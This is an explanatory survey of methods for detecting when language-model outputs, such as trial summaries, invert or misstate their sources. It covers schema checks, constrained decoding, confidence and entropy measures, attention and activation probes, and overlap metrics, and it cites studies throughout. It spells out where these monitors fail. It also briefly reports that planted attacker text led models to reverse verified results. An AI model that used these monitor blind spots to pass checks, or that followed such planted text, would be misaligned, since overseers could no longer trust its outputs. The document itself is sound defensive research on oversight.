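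Suppose an engineer asks whether a railway's signals are safe, meaning they can never send two trains onto the same track. The formula describes a state in which they do. If it is unsatisfiable, no such state exists and the signals are safe. Let $v$ be the verdict and $\rho(v)$ the answer that follows from it, so $\rho(\text{unsatisfiable})$ is "safe" and $\rho(\text{satisfiable})$ is "unsafe".

The model's explanation contains a restatement of the solver's verdict and a conclusion, and either can be wrong. Huang and Deng compare three monitors. A *verdict monitor* compares the restated verdict with the solver's. A *consistency monitor* checks whether the conclusion follows from the restated verdict. A *conclusion monitor* compares the conclusion with $\rho(v)$. The table shows how each would respond when the solver's verdict is "unsatisfiable".

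| Explanation | Verdict monitor | Consistency monitor | Conclusion monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsatisfiable, so the signals are safe" | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| "Unsatisfiable, so the signals are unsafe" | Passes | Flags | Flags |
| "Satisfiable, so the signals are unsafe" | Flags | Passes | Flags |

According to the paper's Theorem 1, the conclusion monitor flags every wrong conclusion and no correct ones, and a monitor can do this only if it reads both the solver's verdict and the stated conclusion. The proof uses the same idea as the matched-pair argument. The explanation in the last row would be correct if the solver had returned "satisfiable", so the consistency monitor, which reads only the explanation, has to pass it. The verdict monitor ignores the conclusion, so it can't distinguish the first two rows.

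Theorem 2 states that such a monitor exists exactly when a program can compute the correct conclusion and substitute it for the model's. The monitor needs $\rho(v)$ to check the conclusion, but a program that has $\rho(v)$ can give it directly to the user, who then receives the correct conclusion whatever the model wrote.

Both theorems assume that the formula captures the user's question, that the solver's verdict is correct, and that the monitor can read the conclusion from the prose without error. If the formula left out one of the junctions, the system could report that unsafe signals were safe and still have a valid certificate.

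The answer must also be binary. With only two options, an explanation that gets both the verdict and the conclusion wrong is always consistent with itself, as in the last row of the table. If there were three options, the two mistakes might conflict, and the consistency monitor could catch some of these explanations.

In Huang and Deng's experiments, text planted by an attacker often led models to state the opposite of a verified result, and warning the models about such text reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

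### Why summaries are harder

A trial report has no single correct summary that a program could compute. "The drug did not reduce deaths" and "Mortality was no lower among patients given the medicine" can both be faithful to the same report, and so can longer versions that mention side effects. A checker therefore has to determine whether the model's summary is faithful to the report, rather than just compare it with one right answer.

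Detecting an error also doesn't always show how to correct it. If the answer must be either "safe" or "unsafe", finding that one is wrong identifies the other as correct. But a checker can find an unsupported claim in a summary without being able to determine what the summary should say instead.

Huang and Deng argue that when the verdict doesn't determine the answer, no check on the output can stop an attacker who controls the explanation. Checking summaries is still possible, because a report that allows many faithful summaries can clearly contradict a particular claim, such as "the drug did reduce deaths".

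A program can compute parts of some summaries. If it has the number of deaths in each group and a fixed statistical test, it can work out whether the drug significantly reduced deaths and write the sentence reporting the result. A claim that the side effects were "manageable" would still have to be checked against the report.

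## What do format, schema and compiler checks establish?

Format, schema and compiler checks establish that other software can read or run an output, but not that the output agrees with its source, so an inverted finding passes as easily as a correct one. They are still useful because they take little compute, give exact results, and catch malformed records that could crash the program receiving them. But making a model follow a strict format can change its answers, and in some tests of small models it made the answers much worse.

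### Parsing, schemas and constrained decoding

Suppose a hospital stores trial summaries as JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. A trial of 1,200 patients found that a drug did not reduce deaths, and a model wrote this record:

```json
{
  "drug": "Drug A",
  "patients": 1200,
  "reduced_deaths": true
}
```

A *parser* checks that the text follows JSON's grammar, for example that every opening bracket has a closing one. A *schema validator* then compares the parsed record with a schema, which lists the required fields and the values each may hold. Here the schema might require "patients" to be a positive whole number and "reduced_deaths" to be true or false. The record passes both checks, although "reduced_deaths" should be false.

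A stricter schema wouldn't catch the inversion. It could exclude impossible values, such as a trial with −5 patients, but it has to allow "true" because some trials do find a benefit. The same record can be correct for one trial and inverted for another, like the summary in a matched pair.

A validator finds a bad record after the model has written it. *Constrained decoding* stops the model from writing one. At each step, software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid record, sets the probability of every other token to zero (a step known as masking) and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens and the model gave token $i$ the probability $p_i$, the new probability is

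$$p_i' = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in A} p_j} \quad \text{if } i \in A, \qquad p_i' = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

Suppose the model has reached the value of "reduced_deaths". It gives a 60% probability to a quotation mark, which would begin the answer "no", 30% to false and 10% to true. The schema doesn't allow text in this field, so the mask removes the quotation mark, and the probabilities become 75% for false and 25% for true. False is still three times as likely as true, because masking never changes the odds between two allowed tokens. But the chance of an inverted record has risen from 10% to 25%. Without the mask, the validator would have rejected most of the model's correct answers because of their form.

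Model suppliers now offer developers this kind of guarantee. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains that the company's earlier "JSON mode" made valid JSON more likely but did not guarantee that it would fit a particular schema. The new feature combined constrained decoding with extra training on complex schemas. In OpenAI's own test, a model with the feature followed the schema every time, while an older model did so less than 40% of the time. OpenAI's current documentation, *Structured Outputs*, says developers need not worry about missing fields or values outside the permitted list, but it does not promise that a permitted value will be correct.

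### What the checks prevent

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks, such as extracting prices from a receipt. The models produced valid records for 11 to 14 of the tasks without constrained decoding, and for all 14 with it. The faster of the two tools tested took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare a schema and slowed most of the models by less than 4%.

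On the receipt, two models had written the prices as text instead of numbers, which could break a program that adds them up. Constrained decoding fixed this completely, and the prices were correct. Constrained decoding did not help when a model got the task wrong. One request called for both a web search and an email, but the smallest model only ever produced the search. The schema accepted this because it required just one action. Another model got full marks for producing both actions, although the text of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

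A validator can also expose gaps that a reader might miss. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that summarized the logs of industrial work shifts for the next crew. All of its outputs were valid JSON, and readers found them plausible. But when the engineers checked the outputs against the schema, every one had a required section that was missing or empty, so a crew could have started work with no record of unfinished tasks.

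The engineers then split the job so that ordinary software copies facts such as times and severity levels straight from the log, and the model makes only the decisions that need judgment, such as whether a problem is still active. This raised the share of outputs that met the schema to 47%, and further fixes raised it to 100%. The test used only 15 invented logs, and the schema check confirms that content is present but not that it is accurate. The model can't invert the copied facts, because the software never takes them from its output, but a record still passes if the model marks an active fault as resolved.

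Simple checks are especially useful early in a project. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (Froimovich, Gal and colleagues, 2025) describes how IBM tests a model that translates COBOL, an old business language, into Java. Some of the checks look for empty output, endlessly repeated text and code that doesn't parse. These checks don't need the original program, and the faults they report are almost always real. At first the model's output often failed them, which helped the team find problems in the model and the surrounding software. Such failures became less common as the project matured.

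### How often valid records contain wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measure of the gap between valid and correct records. It gave 21 models a document, a question and a schema, then compared each value in the model's record with a reference answer. The documents came from Wikipedia passages, scanned pages and recorded meetings. The models received them all as text, so the test did not measure how well they could read images or understand speech.

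In one example, one passage says the film director Hal Ashby was American and another says Ciro Ippolito is Italian. The question is whether they have the same nationality. The schema has a true/false field for the answer. If a model put "true" there, the record would be valid under the schema, but the answer would invert the source.

In the scores that combine all three sources, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were exactly right. The Wikipedia passages make up about 93% of the weight in these scores. The results for each kind of source show how much the gap varies:

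| Source | Most accurate model | Records that fit the schema | Values exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% |
| Scanned pages | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% |
| Meeting transcripts | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% |

The meeting transcripts averaged about 7,400 tokens, much longer than the other documents. In one meeting, the participants described a product's target market as people aged 15 to 35, but a model recorded the range as 25 to 35. The second range wouldn't look odd to someone who hadn't read the transcript.

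These figures overstate how often the models misreported their sources. A value had to match the reference exactly, so a model got no credit for writing "United States" instead of "American" or for listing the right items in a different order. The schema for the film directors also asks for a free-text explanation. If the benchmark scored that field too, hardly any model could have matched it word for word. Singh and colleagues also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could and minimized it elsewhere, so the same models might do better in normal use. The researchers' company, JigsawStack, sells related tools, and its own model came sixth in the overall ranking.

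The benchmark shows that a high rate of valid records is weak evidence that the values in them are correct. Among the 21 models, GPT-5.4 had the highest schema score on the Wikipedia passages, almost 100%, but fewer than half of its records had every value right. The benchmark doesn't report how often models flipped true/false fields, so it gives no rate for inversions.

Singh and colleagues also tried schema enforcement with three models on the meeting transcripts. The share of correct values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. Enforcement did not make every record valid, and for GPT-5.4 the share of valid records fell from 86.9% to 80.8%. The paper doesn't explain this. Some records may have reached the length limit before they were complete, since a mask blocks invalid tokens but can't ensure that the model finishes the record.

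### When enforcing a format changes the answers

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested whether enforcing a schema makes small models less accurate. Three models with fewer than two billion parameters each answered 1,000 questions, including short arithmetic problems and logic puzzles. The prompt merely asked for JSON in one condition, while constrained decoding forced answers into a fixed schema in another. Enforcement raised the share of valid records from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%.

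Much of that loss would have made no difference to software, because many of the correct answers in the first condition were in records that it couldn't use. A breakdown of the outputs makes this clearer:

| Output | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and correct | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Invalid | 38.5% | Under 0.1% |

The share of usable correct answers hardly changed. But without schema enforcement, a validator would have rejected 38.5% of the outputs, and the system could have tried again or asked a person. With enforcement, nearly all the failures would have passed validation. Constrained decoding therefore makes a later format check almost useless as a warning of failure.

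In a second experiment, one of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All of its entries were valid, but the share with the right details fell from 91.5% when the prompt asked for JSON to 48.0% when the schema was enforced. In 102 of the 104 failures under enforcement, the only mistake was the length of the meeting. One user asked for 30 minutes with Leo, and the model booked 180. The schema required a whole number of at least 1, so a calendar program would have accepted the entry. A maximum of 120 would have ruled out this error, but it would still have allowed the model to book 60 minutes instead of 30.

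Enforcing the schema helped SmolLM2-1.7B give more correct answers, because it had done so badly when the prompt only asked for JSON. Ray's tasks were also artificial, and the largest model, whose accuracy fell from 39.0% to 23.7%, had only three billion parameters. The results may not hold for the much larger models that companies offer online.

Other studies suggest that enforcing a format often does little harm to accuracy. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 61.5% when models answered freely, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when software also enforced it. Most of the drop came from asking for the format. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models on tool calls, the structured commands models use to operate other software. For two models whose calls were already valid, enforcement left accuracy unchanged. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the share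 of valid calls by 15.5 points and accuracy by 5.5 points. Ray's main schema left no room for intermediate reasoning, which may partly explain why Ray's results differ.

Ray proposes letting the model solve the problem first and then put the answer into the required format. In a small test with four models, this produced 40.7% correct answers, all in valid records, compared with 26.8% when the model had to begin with the schema. For a trial summary, the model could first write down the report's findings on deaths and then fill in the true/false field. This may make a wrong value less likely, but the validator still can't detect one.

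A schema also determines which answers are possible. If a trial did not measure deaths, both "true" and "false" would misreport it, so the field needs a third option such as "not reported". Even then, the model may not use it. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, gave three small models requests in English and Korean with a list of ten tools, and restricted their answers to the tool names or "None". When no tool suited the request, the restriction made models less likely to answer "None" in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 points. When a request did need a tool, the restriction made all three models more accurate.

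### Compilers and logical filters

A compiler translates program code into a form that a computer can run. It checks more than a parser does, for example whether the program uses an undeclared variable. To illustrate their checks, Froimovich and colleagues put three faults into a Java translation of a COBOL program. The translation passed all the syntax checks. The compiler could detect one fault, because the faulty line used an undeclared variable. Another fault, a wrong setting in a command that stops the program after an error, was found only when a checker compared the Java with the original COBOL.

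Some systems add logical tests. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a model to translate engineering requirements into linear temporal logic, a notation for how a system must behave over time. For example, if $q$ is "the sensor detects an obstacle" and $s$ is "the sensor calibrates", $G(q \to F s)$ means that whenever the sensor detects an obstacle, it must calibrate then or later.

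The system's filter rejects a formula if it doesn't parse, if no sequence of events could satisfy it (a contradiction), or if every sequence would (so it imposes no requirement). In the test, 72.2% of the translations were not equivalent to the reference formula. The filter caught 28.4% of these wrong translations and passed the rest.

The filter can't detect an exact inversion, however good the translator is. A sequence of events satisfies a formula $\varphi$ exactly when it violates the negation $\neg\varphi$. So if some sequences satisfy $\varphi$ and others violate it, the same is true of $\neg\varphi$. Whenever a correct formula passes the filter, its negation therefore passes too.

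Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 of the wrong formulas that had passed but don't list inversions as a separate category. The most common fault, at 41%, was grouping the parts of a formula incorrectly. They still consider the filter worthwhile because a contradictory requirement could produce misleading results in later tests.

Translating mathematics has the same problem. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. Before a system can prove a theorem, someone has to translate the problem from ordinary language into a formal statement. Lean rejects statements that make no sense, such as one that adds a number to a set, but it doesn't check whether a statement matches the original problem. Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, point out that "x = 42" and "x = 43" both compile.

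In one study, a model translated 300 competition problems, with solutions supplied, and a different model judged whether each translation was faithful. A translation counted as faithful only if the judge approved it four times out of four. At first, 73.0% of the translations compiled, and 54.3% both compiled and were faithful. When the model could use the compiler's error messages to revise its work, these figures rose to 96.0% and 74.3%. But among the translations that compiled, the faithful share barely changed, from about 74% to 77%. Adding feedback on meaning raised the share of all translations that both compiled and were faithful only to 76.3%.

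When Hirtz and colleagues withheld the solutions, the model often guessed the answer and wrote it into the statement. Of 158 compiling translations that contained a guess, 73 had the wrong answer. Such an error may be discovered later, because nobody can prove a false statement. An omitted condition is harder to notice. If a problem requires the smallest number with some property and the translation requires only a number with that property, a system may correctly prove the easier statement and leave the original problem unsolved.

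## Do token patterns and model confidence reveal the error?

Token patterns reveal some failures very well, such as repetitive text, but an inversion usually leaves no such pattern. A model's confidence can expose an inversion that arose by chance, because the model gave the wrong word a low probability. It doesn't help when the model was confident in the wrong claim. Detectors that read the model's internal computation use more information, but in tests on summaries most did only slightly better than chance.

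### Repetition alarms

Language models sometimes repeat a phrase until they reach the length limit. A simple rule can detect such a loop, regardless of what the text means, by counting how many of the latest tokens repeat earlier ones or how often the latest short phrase has already occurred.

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) tested whether alarms come early enough to prevent a loop. Three open models, Apertus, Llama and Mistral, gave ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts on subjects such as mathematics, programming and medicine. Claude Sonnet 5 marked where each loop began, and people checked its work on the test responses. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that at most 5% of normal responses in a separate validation set raised an alarm.

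One of their measures was *AUROC*, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen bad output a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. A rule that flagged the last token of any response that reached the length limit scored about 0.999 on all three models, because every loop ran to the limit and very few normal responses did. But the rule could never give early warning, since it typically flagged a loop 3,000 tokens or more after the loop began.

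The table shows how often each monitor's first alarm came before the loop, as a share of the loops it flagged.

| Monitor | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length rule | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Repetition rule | 27% | 36% | 20% |
| Activation probe | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |

The repetition rule caught nearly every loop, but it gave early warnings only slightly more often than random alarms. The activation probe warned before most loops on two of the three models, but its rate fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral on prompts from two sources that were not in its training data.

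Repetition rules work because a loop fills thousands of tokens with the same text. An inversion may differ from a correct summary by only one ordinary word. If the source says a drug did not reduce deaths, the output "The trial found that the drug did reduce deaths" is wrong, but it repeats nothing and has a normal length, so nothing in it would trigger a rule that counts words or phrases.

An early warning may not be possible either. In the earlier example of a chance error, the model gives "not" a 97% probability but the software picks "reduce". Until that choice, the model's computation is exactly the same as for a faithful summary that begins with the same words, so a monitor could detect that an error was possible but not that it was about to happen.

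### How probable each word was

Once the software has picked "reduce", a monitor can look up that word's probability, which was only 3%. This is a useful clue that the text alone doesn't contain.

Monitors also use *entropy*, which measures how widely the model spread its probabilities over the possible next tokens. If token $i$ has probability $p_i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

With a 97% probability of "not" and 3% of "reduce", the entropy is about 0.13 nats, compared with 0.69 for an even split. Entropy depends only on the probabilities before the choice, so it is the same whichever word the software picks. Entropy at this step therefore can't distinguish the inverted summary from the faithful one.

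A low-probability word isn't always a mistake. A model may choose "mortality" over "deaths", and both are correct. Many monitors therefore average over the whole text. *Perplexity* is the usual measure, and for a text of $T$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t\right)$$

Perplexity averages over all the tokens, so it can hide a single wrong word. Suppose a summary has 50 tokens, and 49 of them each had a probability of 80%. If the other token is "not" with a probability of 97%, the perplexity is 1.25. If it is "reduce" with a probability of 3%, the perplexity is 1.33, the same as for a faithful summary in which every token had a probability of 75%.

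These calculations assume that the model gave the correct word the higher probability. If it mishandled the negation in the source and gave "reduce" 97%, the inverted summary would look confident, and a monitor would be more likely to flag the correct summary.

Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, tested perplexity on question answering with the relevant passages in the model's prompt. When they had a model plant one unsupported detail in an answer, such as a changed name or date, perplexity separated the altered answers from the supported ones with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91. On 875 human-labeled answers, the average AUROC was only 0.58. Planted errors may be easier to detect because they interrupt text that otherwise follows the passages closely.

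Perplexity could also be lower for unsupported answers than for supported ones, making the unsupported answers look more confident. This was usually the case in the two worst combinations of model and dataset when the model received only one passage, where the AUROC fell to 0.29 and 0.20. With a second passage, it rose to about 0.75. Ansari and Agrahari found that when the decisive fact was missing, a model might answer from what it had learned in training and give that answer a high probability. A summarizer normally has the whole document, but what it learned in training can still override the document, and the error may then look confident.

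### Semantic entropy

Token probabilities also mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. When asked for the capital of France, a model may put nearly all its probability on answers that mean Paris but split it between "Paris" and "It's Paris". Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* by measuring how much answers vary in meaning rather than wording.

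Their method asks the model the same question ten times. Software puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, and then computes the entropy of the groups. In the simplest version, the probability $p(c)$ of group $c$ is the share of answers in it:

$$SE = -\sum_c p(c) \ln p(c)$$

If five answers say a drug reduced deaths and five say it did not, the semantic entropy is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats. If all ten agree, it is 0, even if they contradict the trial's finding.

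A split among the answers also doesn't show which are wrong. The entropy is about 0.33 nats whether one of the ten answers inverts the source or nine do.

The ten samples may even miss a chance error in the delivered summary. At the 3% error rate above, all ten new answers would be faithful about 74% of the time, so their semantic entropy would be 0 even though the delivered summary was inverted. A monitor can avoid this by including the delivered claim in the comparison, as Farquhar and colleagues did for biographies written by GPT-4. They split each biography into claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and grouped the original claim with three new answers. If the original claim were inverted and the three new answers were faithful, the semantic entropy would be 0.56 nats.

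Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning. The models answered these questions without a source document.

Semantic entropy works less well on summaries than on trivia questions. *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport* (2025) measured how much the average quality of outputs improved when a system discarded the most uncertain ones. On this scale, 0 is no better than discarding outputs at random and 1 is ideal. For two open models, semantic entropy scored 0.541 and 0.593 on trivia questions but only 0.029 and 0.149 on news summaries.

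### Confident errors

Confidence can fail to reveal an error even when a model is able to give the right answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model had answered correctly every time. They then asked the questions in a different setting, for example posing as a child who needed help with a school project, and collected the wrong answers.

Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the confidence threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. This was true whether confidence was measured by token probability, the gap between the two most probable tokens, or semantic entropy. For a version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, about 20% of the wrong answers began with a token that had a probability of at least 90%. A larger version of Gemma did no better than a smaller one.

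Drawing less varied samples can hide more errors. *HACK* (2025) found even more errors made with high certainty, as measured by semantic entropy, when it lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5.

The results show that a confident output isn't necessarily correct, but they don't measure how often a model confidently inverts a source, because these questions had no source document.

### Attention to the source

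Some detectors read the model's internal computation while it writes. This computation depends on the source, so the proof that output-only monitors must miss some inversions doesn't settle whether these detectors can work. They can catch an error only if the model's activations or attention differ in some detectable way when it contradicts the source.

*Attention* is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens to compute the next one. Each of its many attention heads gives every earlier token a weight. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compared the weight on the source with the weight on the text the model had already written. *LEMON* (*LEMON* (2026)) describes the comparison as a ratio for each head:

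$$\rho = \frac{\bar{A}_p}{\bar{A}_p + \bar{A}_r}$$

Here $\bar{A}_p$ is the average weight on the tokens of the prompt, including the source, and $\bar{A}_r$ is the average weight on the response so far. A low ratio means the head relied mainly on the model's own text, which may be a sign of invention. Chuang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on these ratios and found it as effective as a detector that used all of the model's activations. A classifier trained on one model also worked on a larger one without retraining.

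An inversion does not necessarily lower the ratio. A model that changes "the drug did not reduce deaths" to "the drug did reduce deaths" may still attend closely to the words "reduce deaths" in the source. The ratio measures how much attention the source received, not whether the word "not" had the right effect on the summary.

*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on unfaithful summaries of news articles. One of them, ReDeEP, combines attention to the source with an estimate of how much the model relied on knowledge from training. The researchers also found that when certain attention heads copy from earlier text, the copying supports correct answers but also activates neurons that raise entropy, so faithful text can look uncertain. Their own method, also called INTRYGUE, starts from token entropy and lowers it when those heads appear to be copying.

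The table gives the range of AUROCs across three models on the CNN/Daily Mail articles and six models on XSum, a collection of news articles with very short summaries. For INTRYGUE, it shows the version that did better on long outputs.

| Method | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.48–0.52 | 0.47–0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.52–0.57 | 0.61–0.67 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.49–0.60 | 0.49–0.60 |
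| ReDeEP | 0.57–0.63 | 0.60–0.69 |
| INTRYGUE | 0.60–0.69 | 0.62–0.73 |

Many of these scores are close to 0.5, and repeated runs often varied by 0.05 or more. The models had only 4 to 13 billion parameters, so much larger ones might give different results. The test also did not report inversions separately from other unfaithful content. INTRYGUE might do worse on inversions than on invented details, because an inverted sentence can copy almost every word of its source, and copying makes the method less likely to flag an error.

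### Activation probes

A probe can learn its own signal instead of relying on a fixed formula. Developers train it on activations from faithful and unfaithful outputs. If $h$ is the list of activations, a linear probe estimates the probability of an error as

$$P(\text{unfaithful}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

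A probe can use activations from a model other than the one that wrote the summary. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, gave the source and the finished response to a second model and trained a probe on that model's activations. This method can check text from a company that doesn't reveal its model's activations. It may also detect a contradiction that the first model missed.

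The probe's AUROC on summaries ranged from 0.770 to 0.838, depending on the second model. This is clearly better than chance but lower than its scores on the other two tasks, answering questions and turning data into text. When Rathmayr and colleagues tested the probe on summaries from another dataset without retraining it, its AUROC fell to between 0.643 and 0.704.

Rathmayr and colleagues also asked the second model directly whether the response contained anything unsupported. Across all three tasks, its answers had an AUROC of 0.418 to 0.728, while probes on the same models scored 0.879 to 0.894. The activations therefore contained information that the models' answers did not reflect. They used only one simple prompt, so a better one might narrow the gap.

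High scores on a mixture of tasks can be misleading. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined ReDeEP on the same collection of responses. For one version of Llama, ReDeEP had an overall AUROC of 0.73 but only 0.58 on summaries. A rule that flagged every data-to-text response and no others scored 0.71 overall. Like the length rule for repetition loops, it worked because of the makeup of the test, in which the data-to-text task had by far the highest error rate.

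The same researchers trained a linear probe on this collection. It scored 0.80 there but 0.51 on a different set of questions. On summaries, a probe trained only on other summaries scored 0.60, compared with 0.53 for one trained on question answering and 0.45 for one trained on data-to-text.

Other studies disagree about how well such detectors transfer. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) reports that a probe trained on one news dataset succeeded on another. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that combining activations from several layers helped in new domains. But *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that the neurons associated with errors differed among six domains in all five models tested. A company that uses a probe on medical summaries would therefore need to test it on medical summaries.

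### Negated statements

Negation is a particular problem for probes. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to recognize true statements such as "The city of Paris is in France," then tested them on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." In some early layers of a Llama model, the AUROC was close to 0, meaning the probes almost always ranked false statements above true ones. A probe that had learned only whether the city and country matched would behave this way. Probes on the middle layers handled both kinds of statement well.

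The choice of model matters too. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on six topics and counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. Probes succeeded on all six topics with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and on none with the much smaller Llama-2-7B. Both studies used general facts, so they tested whether a model represents a statement as true, not whether it detects a conflict with a document.

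Recent models still make mistakes with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases after the researchers negated the question. For example, a model asked what is *not* the capital of Spain might still answer "Madrid".

If a model overlooks the "not" in a trial report that a drug did not work, its computation may be much the same as for a report that the drug worked. Its confidence could then be high, and a probe on its activations might have little to detect. A second model that reads the report could catch the error, unless it also overlooks the "not".

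## Do word overlap and embeddings register reversed meaning?

Word overlap and embeddings are poor at detecting reversed meaning, even though both compare the output with its source or another reference text. They measure how similar two texts are, and a sentence that reverses another often scores as more similar to it than a good paraphrase does. Training an embedding model on negated sentences helps, but so far only partly, and it makes the model worse at some other tasks.

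### Counting shared words

The standard measure of word overlap for summaries is ROUGE, which Lin introduced in *ROUGE* (2004). It counts the *n-grams*, or sequences of $n$ words, that a summary shares with a reference. Lin's references were summaries written by people. A monitor has no such summary of a new document, so it would have to use the source as the reference.

If the summary contains $c$ n-grams, the reference contains $r$, and they share $m$, then

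$$P = \frac{m}{c}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{r}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{c+r}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of the summary that appears in the reference. Recall, $R$, is the share of the reference that appears in the summary. $F_1$ combines the two.

In the running example, the source is "The trial found that the drug did not reduce deaths", which has 10 words. The inverted summary drops "not" and keeps the other 9. The faithful summary is "Mortality was no lower among patients given the medicine", which shares only the word "the" with the source. Ignoring case, the scores are:

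| Summary | Precision, single words | Recall, single words | F1, single words | F1, word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted | 9/9 | 9/10 | 0.95 | 14/17, or 0.82 |
| Faithful | 1/9 | 1/10 | 0.11 | 0 |

A monitor that flagged low scores would flag the faithful summary and pass the inverted one. No threshold fixes this, because any threshold high enough to flag the inverted summary also flags the faithful one. The problem gets worse with length: a summary that copied a 50-word passage but left out a "not" would have a single-word F1 of 0.99.

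Single-word scores also ignore word order. "The placebo outperformed the drug" gets a perfect score against "The drug outperformed the placebo". In *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization*, Zmandar, El-Haj and Rayson (2023) swapped neighboring words in summaries of company reports, and the single-word score never changed. The word-pair score fell every time, but the placebo sentence would still get 0.75, far above the faithful summary's score of 0 in the table.

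*Towards Neural Similarity Evaluators* (Kané, Kocyigit et al., 2019) points out that adding a few negations to a summary reverses its meaning but leaves its ROUGE score high, while a paraphrase can score low. On a standard set of sentence pairs, ROUGE had a correlation of 0.47 with people's ratings of similarity, compared with 0.92 for a language model trained on such ratings.

### From words to embeddings

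An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a word or a longer text. Programs usually compare two embeddings, $u$ and $v$, by their *cosine similarity*:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

It is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues proposed in *BERTScore* (2019), applies this to individual tokens. A language model called BERT, or a similar one, gives each token an embedding that depends on the surrounding words. The program matches each token in the reference with the most similar token in the summary, and averages the similarities to get recall. Matching in the other direction gives precision:

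$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{j} \cos(a_i, b_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l}\max_{i} \cos(a_i, b_j)$$

Here $a_1, \dots, a_k$ are the embeddings of the reference's tokens, and $b_1, \dots, b_l$ are the embeddings of the summary's tokens. Comparing embeddings makes BERTScore much better than word counting at recognizing paraphrases, such as "consumers prefer imported cars" for "people like foreign cars".

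Matching words by embedding similarity does little to detect inversions, because nearly every word in an inverted summary still has a close match in the source. For example, if the summary's nine words each have a similarity of 0.98 to their counterparts, and the leftover "not" in the source has a similarity of 0.5 to its nearest match, the F1 is about 0.96.

*MedMeta* (2026) reports a test close to the drug-trial example. Language models wrote the conclusions of medical meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies, once from the original studies and once from negated versions. The average BERTScores of the two sets differed by at most 0.01 for each of the six model setups, and in four setups the conclusions from the negated studies scored slightly higher. The models may not have followed every negated study, so some of the conclusions from the negated studies may have been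 correct.

BERTScore can miss omissions too. *Sci2Pol* (2025) gives the example of an AI-written policy brief whose score hardly changed when the researchers deleted large parts of it.

Other systems use a single embedding for a whole sentence or passage. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) adapted BERT to produce these embeddings. Comparing two texts then takes one cosine calculation, which is fast enough for searching large collections. But that one number has to reflect the texts' subject, wording and style as well as whether they agree.

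Embedding models place opposites close together because of how they learn. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the *distributional hypothesis*, the idea that a word's meaning can be learned from the words around it. "Increased" and "reduced" both fit into "the drug ___ the risk of death", so learning from context does little to separate them. In the paper's example, a widely used model called MPNet gave "Global warming is real" a similarity of 0.81 to "Global warming is a hoax", but only 0.78 to "There is no doubt that global warming is real".

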